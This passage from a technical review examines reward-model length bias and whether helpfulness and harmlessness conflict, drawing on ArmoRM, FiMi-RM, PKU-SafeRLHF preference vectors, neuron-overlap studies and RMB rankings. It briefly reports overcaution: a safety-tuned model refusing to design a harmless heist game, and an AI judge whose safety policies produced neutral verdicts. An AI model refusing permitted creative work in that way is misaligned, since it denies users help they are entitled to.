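The curves probably did better than the fixed penalty mostly because that penalty was the same for every reward model, although the models' scores have very different scales. It was far too small for some models and too large for others. ArmoRM fits its penalty to each head, and a line fitted to each reward model would also have brought the correlation close to zero. On RewardBench, each local fit used 90% of the responses, which leaves little room for curvature. The researchers also measured the correlations on the same responses they used to fit the curves.

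Training results suggest a smaller advantage for the local regression. Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to train a Llama 3 model and measured how often a judge preferred its answers, adjusting for length. In one setup, this win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the fixed penalty and 50.5% with the local regression, so the crude linear penalty achieved most of the gain.

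*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes a method, FiMi-RM, that learns the relation between length and reward during training. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score from the number of tokens alone. The reward model then learns to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two every eight steps. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A straight-line penalty therefore deducts too much from long responses, because it keeps growing after the length bonus has stopped.

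The effect on accuracy shows what such a correction costs. These figures are for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B and tested on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data:

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response is longer | Preferred response is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

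FiMi-RM made far fewer mistakes when people preferred the shorter response and more when they preferred the longer one, with almost no change overall. The researchers attribute the added mistakes to the removal of a shortcut, but some could equally come from lost sensitivity to useful detail, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. An assistant trained with FiMi-RM had a length-adjusted win rate of 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for the standard reward model. ODIN, which separates length from quality during training but assumes a linear relation between them, reached 58.9%. This is modest evidence that fitting a curve helps, because ODIN also differs from FiMi-RM in other ways.

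### What the RewardBench scores can show

In mid-2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, close to the 89.3 of a HelpSteer2 reward model more than 40 times its size. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include the only published test of ArmoRM's components. In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues replaced the gating network with one fixed set of weights:

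| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bradley–Terry model | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| ArmoRM, gating network | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

(The overall score also includes a fifth category at half weight.)

The gating network accounts for 4.1 points of the improvement, nearly all of it from Chat Hard and Reasoning. Both versions of ArmoRM include the verbosity penalty, so comparing them doesn't show how much the penalty contributes. Comparing the original model with the fixed-weight version doesn't show this either, because that version adds both the 19 heads and the penalty.

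RewardBench is also a poor benchmark for judging a verbosity penalty. Huang and colleagues point out that always choosing the shorter response would be right 60% of the time overall and 90% of the time on Chat Hard. When they varied the strength of their own correction, reward models scored highest at 1.4 times the strength needed to remove the correlation with length, a setting that favours short answers.

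Given this, it is surprising that ArmoRM with fixed weights did slightly worse on Chat Hard than the original model, even with the penalty in place. The penalty may have been too weak to matter there, or the new heads may have offset it. The 14.5-point jump with the gating network could come from a better choice of heads for each prompt or from a larger verbosity deduction on these prompts, since the gating network also controls $\Lambda(x)$. To find out, someone would have to set every $\lambda$ to zero, retrain the gating network and compare the results, ideally on a benchmark where short answers have no advantage.

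## What learned helpfulness and safety scores show

ArmoRM can score any response for both helpfulness and safety, so researchers can use it to add safety scores to datasets that have none, such as UltraFeedback. A correlation between these scores is not equivalent to one between human ratings, because the heads that produce the scores share one network and their correlation changes with the responses they score.

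### From human ratings to reward heads

In the design by Wang and colleagues, every head applies its own weights $w_i$ to the same list of numbers, $f$. Before the verbosity correction, the Pearson correlation between the scores of heads $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j}{\sqrt{(w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i)\,(w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_j)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the covariances between the numbers in $f$ over the responses being scored. A different set of responses has a different $\Sigma$, so the same two heads can correlate positively on one dataset and negatively on another.

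For example, suppose $f$ contains only two numbers, one for how well written a response is and one for how fully it complies with the request. The helpfulness head adds them, while the safety head subtracts compliance from writing quality. If the two numbers are unrelated and have variances $V_q$ and $V_c$, the heads correlate at

$$r = \frac{V_q - V_c}{V_q + V_c}$$

The correlation is +1 on everyday prompts where every response complies, because $V_c$ is zero. It falls to −0.50 on dangerous prompts where the variance in compliance is three times the variance in quality.

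Heads can also correlate more strongly than the ratings they predict. Suppose people rate both attributes on the same responses, each head accounts for half of the variance in its rating, and the heads' prediction errors are unrelated. A correlation of 0.60 between the heads then corresponds to only 0.30 between the ratings.

ArmoRM's safety head was trained on the provocative prompts in BeaverTails, so it learned whatever features distinguished safe from unsafe responses there. These may include a warning tone or the wording of a refusal as well as the absence of harm. Tone and wording can still raise or lower the score on a question about vitamins, even if neither answer is dangerous.

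### Rescoring UltraFeedback with a safety head

*Helpful or Safe?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used this head to test what UltraFeedback's preference labels contain. Many developers train on a version with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response per prompt. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the chosen response is the one that GPT-4 scored highest of the four, and the rejected response is a random pick from the other three. The researchers rescored 500 random pairs:

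| Scorer | Agreement with the label | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model | 73.0% | 0.46 |
| ArmoRM, overall score | 74.6% | 0.49 |
| ArmoRM, safety head | 45.2% | −0.10 |

They regard the results as consistent with labels that encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

The correlation of −0.10 weakly supports that. The safety head agreed with the label on 226 pairs, while random guessing would agree on about 250. The reported p-value of 0.033 means guessing would produce a gap this large in about 3% of samples. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.18 to −0.01, so the label and the safety head may be almost unrelated.

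If there is a real negative correlation, it may have little to do with harm. Cui and colleagues added no safety-oriented conversations to UltraFeedback, so both responses are probably harmless in most pairs. Suppose the safety head guesses at random on those pairs. For agreement to be as low as 45.2%, at least 9.6% of all pairs would have to differ in safety, even if the label favoured the less safe response in every one of them. If the label favoured it in 70% of them, 24% of all pairs would have to differ. Both shares seem high for this dataset, but if agreement were 49.6%, the top of the confidence interval, the minimum would be less than 1%.

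A slight bias on harmless pairs is a more likely explanation. If the head learned from BeaverTails that short, cautious responses are safe, it may score the less detailed of two harmless answers higher, while GPT-4 prefers the more detailed one. Length or style would then produce the negative correlation. Checking the agreement rate separately for risky prompts, and for pairs of similar length, would help distinguish this bias from a real trade-off.

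The general scorers' higher agreement with the labels is inconclusive. ArmoRM learned five of its heads from UltraFeedback ratings, so its overall score is not an independent check, but Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which did not train on that dataset, agreed almost as often. Both results show that the labels reflect something like general quality. Since GPT-4 never rated safety for UltraFeedback, the simplest reading is that the labels mostly don't reflect safety.

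### Directions inside ArmoRM

Looking inside the network might show whether ArmoRM represents helpfulness and safety as opposites. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied a set of inspection tools to ArmoRM and an older Skywork reward model, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Nadaf represented each attribute as a direction in the model's internal numbers and compared the directions by cosine similarity:

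$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarities between attributes ranged from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 in the Skywork model, so no two attributes pointed in opposing directions.

This does not compare ArmoRM's heads, however. The Skywork model has only one head, so the directions for both models presumably come from differences between preferred and rejected responses. Preferred responses may share features, such as fluency, that make all the similarities positive. Even a cosine between two heads' weights would equal the correlation between their scores only in special cases, for instance if the numbers in $f$ were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

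Nadaf also listed the ten internal components that contributed most to the score for each attribute. When the lists for two attributes were combined, 43% to 67% of the components in ArmoRM were on both lists, compared with 82% to 100% in the Skywork model. ArmoRM may therefore handle the attributes more separately. But a component's contribution was only weakly related to its causal importance. Nadaf swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected response and measured how much the score changed. In ArmoRM, the rank correlation between this change and the component's contribution averaged −0.03, based on one pair of responses per attribute.

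### Helpfulness and harmlessness learned from the same pairs

PKU-SafeRLHF makes a cleaner comparison possible, because its annotators labelled both attributes on the same responses. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used it to train four copies of a language model with direct preference optimisation. One copy learned to prefer the more helpful response and another the less helpful one, while the other two did the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the weights of opposite copies gives a "preference vector" for each attribute:

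$$\phi_{\text{helpful}} = \theta_{\text{helpful}+} - \theta_{\text{helpful}-}$$

The subtraction cancels any change that both copies share, such as getting used to the dataset's style. Liang and colleagues repeated this with three base models and compared the directions of the weight changes:

| Base model | Helpful and harmless vectors | More helpful and less helpful copies | More harmless and less harmless copies |
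|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.382 | −0.652 | −0.607 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | −0.711 | −0.677 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.339 | −0.496 | −0.467 |

The helpful and harmless vectors have a moderate, positive cosine similarity. Chance can't explain this, because two random directions in a space of billions of weights would have a cosine very close to zero. Retraining with different random seeds also produced almost the same vectors, with cosines of about 0.98 or higher.

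An idealised calculation links these cosines to the labels. In one small training step, each pair $p$ moves the weights along some direction $g_p$, forwards or backwards depending on its label. Let $h_p$ and $s_p$ be the helpfulness and harmlessness labels, coded as +1 or −1. If the directions are equally long and perpendicular to each other,

$$\cos(\phi_{\text{helpful}}, \phi_{\text{harmless}}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_p h_p s_p = 1 - 2c$$

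where $c$ is the conflict rate. Cosines of 0.34 to 0.40 would then mean that the labels conflict in 30% to 33% of pairs, close to the rough estimate of a third from annotator agreement in Safe RLHF.

The match may be a coincidence. If training behaved like one small step, copies trained on opposite labels would move in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but the observed cosines range from −0.47 to −0.71. The pairs also don't push in perpendicular directions, and if many of them reward the same habit, such as adding a warning, that habit can dominate both vectors.

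Adding both vectors to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its predicted helpfulness from 0.25 to 1.39 and its predicted harmlessness from −2.27 to 3.59. Liang and colleagues attribute the small trade-off to a partial alignment between the two objectives. Mild trade-offs appeared when they varied the strength of each vector in finer steps. The scores came from reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the same dataset used to derive the vectors, so they may miss some drawbacks. In one published example, a user asked how to design the escape in a game about robbing a convenience store. The model suggested sneaking past the clerk when only the helpfulness vector was added, but refused to design a game involving cruelty when both were.

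Training on one objective after the other gives similar results. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained three models for safety and then for helpfulness. The models kept 94% of their safety gains after the second stage, and 90% with stronger training. If the two objectives were strongly opposed, helpfulness training should have undone more of the gains, although the result also depends on how much that training changed the models.

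### Shared neurons in 54 reward models

The strongest evidence for opposition between helpfulness and harmlessness inside reward models comes from *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026). The two University of Copenhagen researchers trained 54 reward models on the helpful part of Anthropic's data, the harmless part, or both. They used three sizes each of two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with three random seeds for each setup.

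Models trained on one part often did the opposite of models trained on the other. The clearest case is XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and harmless ones that merely sound unsafe:

| Training data | Accuracy when refusing is right | Accuracy when answering is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmless only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

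A model trained on one part of the data nearly always prefers either the answer or the refusal, so its average score is close to chance. A model trained on both parts is much better at telling when to prefer each. Tanwar and Atanasova instead stress that mixed training loses abilities. They report that the mixed models got right only 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one single-objective model got right. This measure exaggerates the loss, because a model that always prefers refusals and one that never does will between them get every choice between an answer and a refusal right, even if neither recognises which requests are dangerous.

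To see how the models represent the two objectives, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons, or internal units, that were most active on each model's own kind of data. About 50% of the neurons in either the helpfulness or the harmlessness set belonged to both. Random sets with the same number of neurons per layer overlapped by about 30%. Some of the extra overlap is probably unrelated to the objectives, since the models started from the same pre-trained network and some neurons may be active on almost any text. Measuring each model's overlap with one trained on an unrelated preference would show how much.

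Switching off the shared neurons lowered the mixed models' accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the activity of the shared neurons from a helpful-only model into a mixed one, and did the same from a harmless-only model. They scored each task +1 if both changes moved the mixed model's performance in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect:

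| Tasks | Shared neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.500 | +0.375 |
| Helpfulness | −0.039 | +0.088 |

The two changes worked against each other in at least half of the cases on harmlessness tasks, but were about as likely to agree as to disagree on helpfulness tasks. The neurons therefore have opposing effects mainly when a task involves safety, and the study gives little evidence of a general conflict.

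Even this result is hard to interpret because the helpful and harmless parts of the training data use different prompts, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that their topics barely overlap. The opposing effects could therefore come from the prompts as much as from the two attributes. Training both kinds of model on the same PKU-SafeRLHF pairs would remove this confound. Larger models would also be worth using, since Bai and colleagues found that they handled mixed data with much less loss.

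### Comparing reward models in RMB

A negative correlation that seems to show a trade-off comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models. It tests helpfulness on 2,134 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 1,021 provocative ones, with GPT-4's scores deciding which responses are better. In its harder "best-of-N" test, a model succeeds on an item only if it ranks the best response above every worse one. Zhou and colleagues ranked ten models on each attribute:

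| Reward model | Rank on helpfulness | Rank on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 10 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 5 | 3 |
| Skywork critic 70B | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 1 |
| InternLM2 7B reward | 8 | 7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 9 | 2 |
| Skywork critic 8B | 10 | 6 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 260, which gives a Spearman correlation of

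$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 260}{10 \times (10^2 - 1)} = -0.58$$

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of −0.57 and conclude that there is a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The correlation is not statistically significant at the 5% level, because with only ten models it would have to be stronger than about ±0.65.

The result also depends heavily on which models and which test go into it. RMB includes 19 reward models and a simpler pairwise test, and its published scores give these correlations:

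| Models | Best-of-N test | Pairwise test |
|---|---|---|
| The ten in the ranking | −0.58 | +0.35 |
| The ten with the best overall scores | −0.67 | +0.08 |
| All 19 | +0.55 | +0.69 |

(The +0.35 is unreliable. The two Skywork critics have identical harmlessness scores on both tests, which may be an error, and leaving them out changes it to −0.29.)

Across all 19 models, those that judge helpfulness well also tend to judge harmlessness well. The negative correlations appear only among the stronger models, and selecting models by overall score can produce them. A model that is mediocre on one attribute needs to be good on the other to get a high overall score, just as a response in PRISM could win by being either very helpful or very safe. Safety policies may also have contributed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's last place, since Zhou and colleagues note that these policies sometimes led language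 models used as judges to give neutral verdicts on harmful content. Without Claude, the correlation among the other nine is −0.42.

RMB measures how accurately each model judges helpfulness and harmlessness, using different prompts for each. Even a reliable correlation between the two scores would only show whether models that judge one well also judge the other well, not whether helpful responses tend to be harmless. A perfect judge would score 100% on both tests even if the more helpful response were always the more harmful one. A model trained mostly on everyday conversations could do well on one test and badly on the other even if helpfulness and harmlessness always went together.
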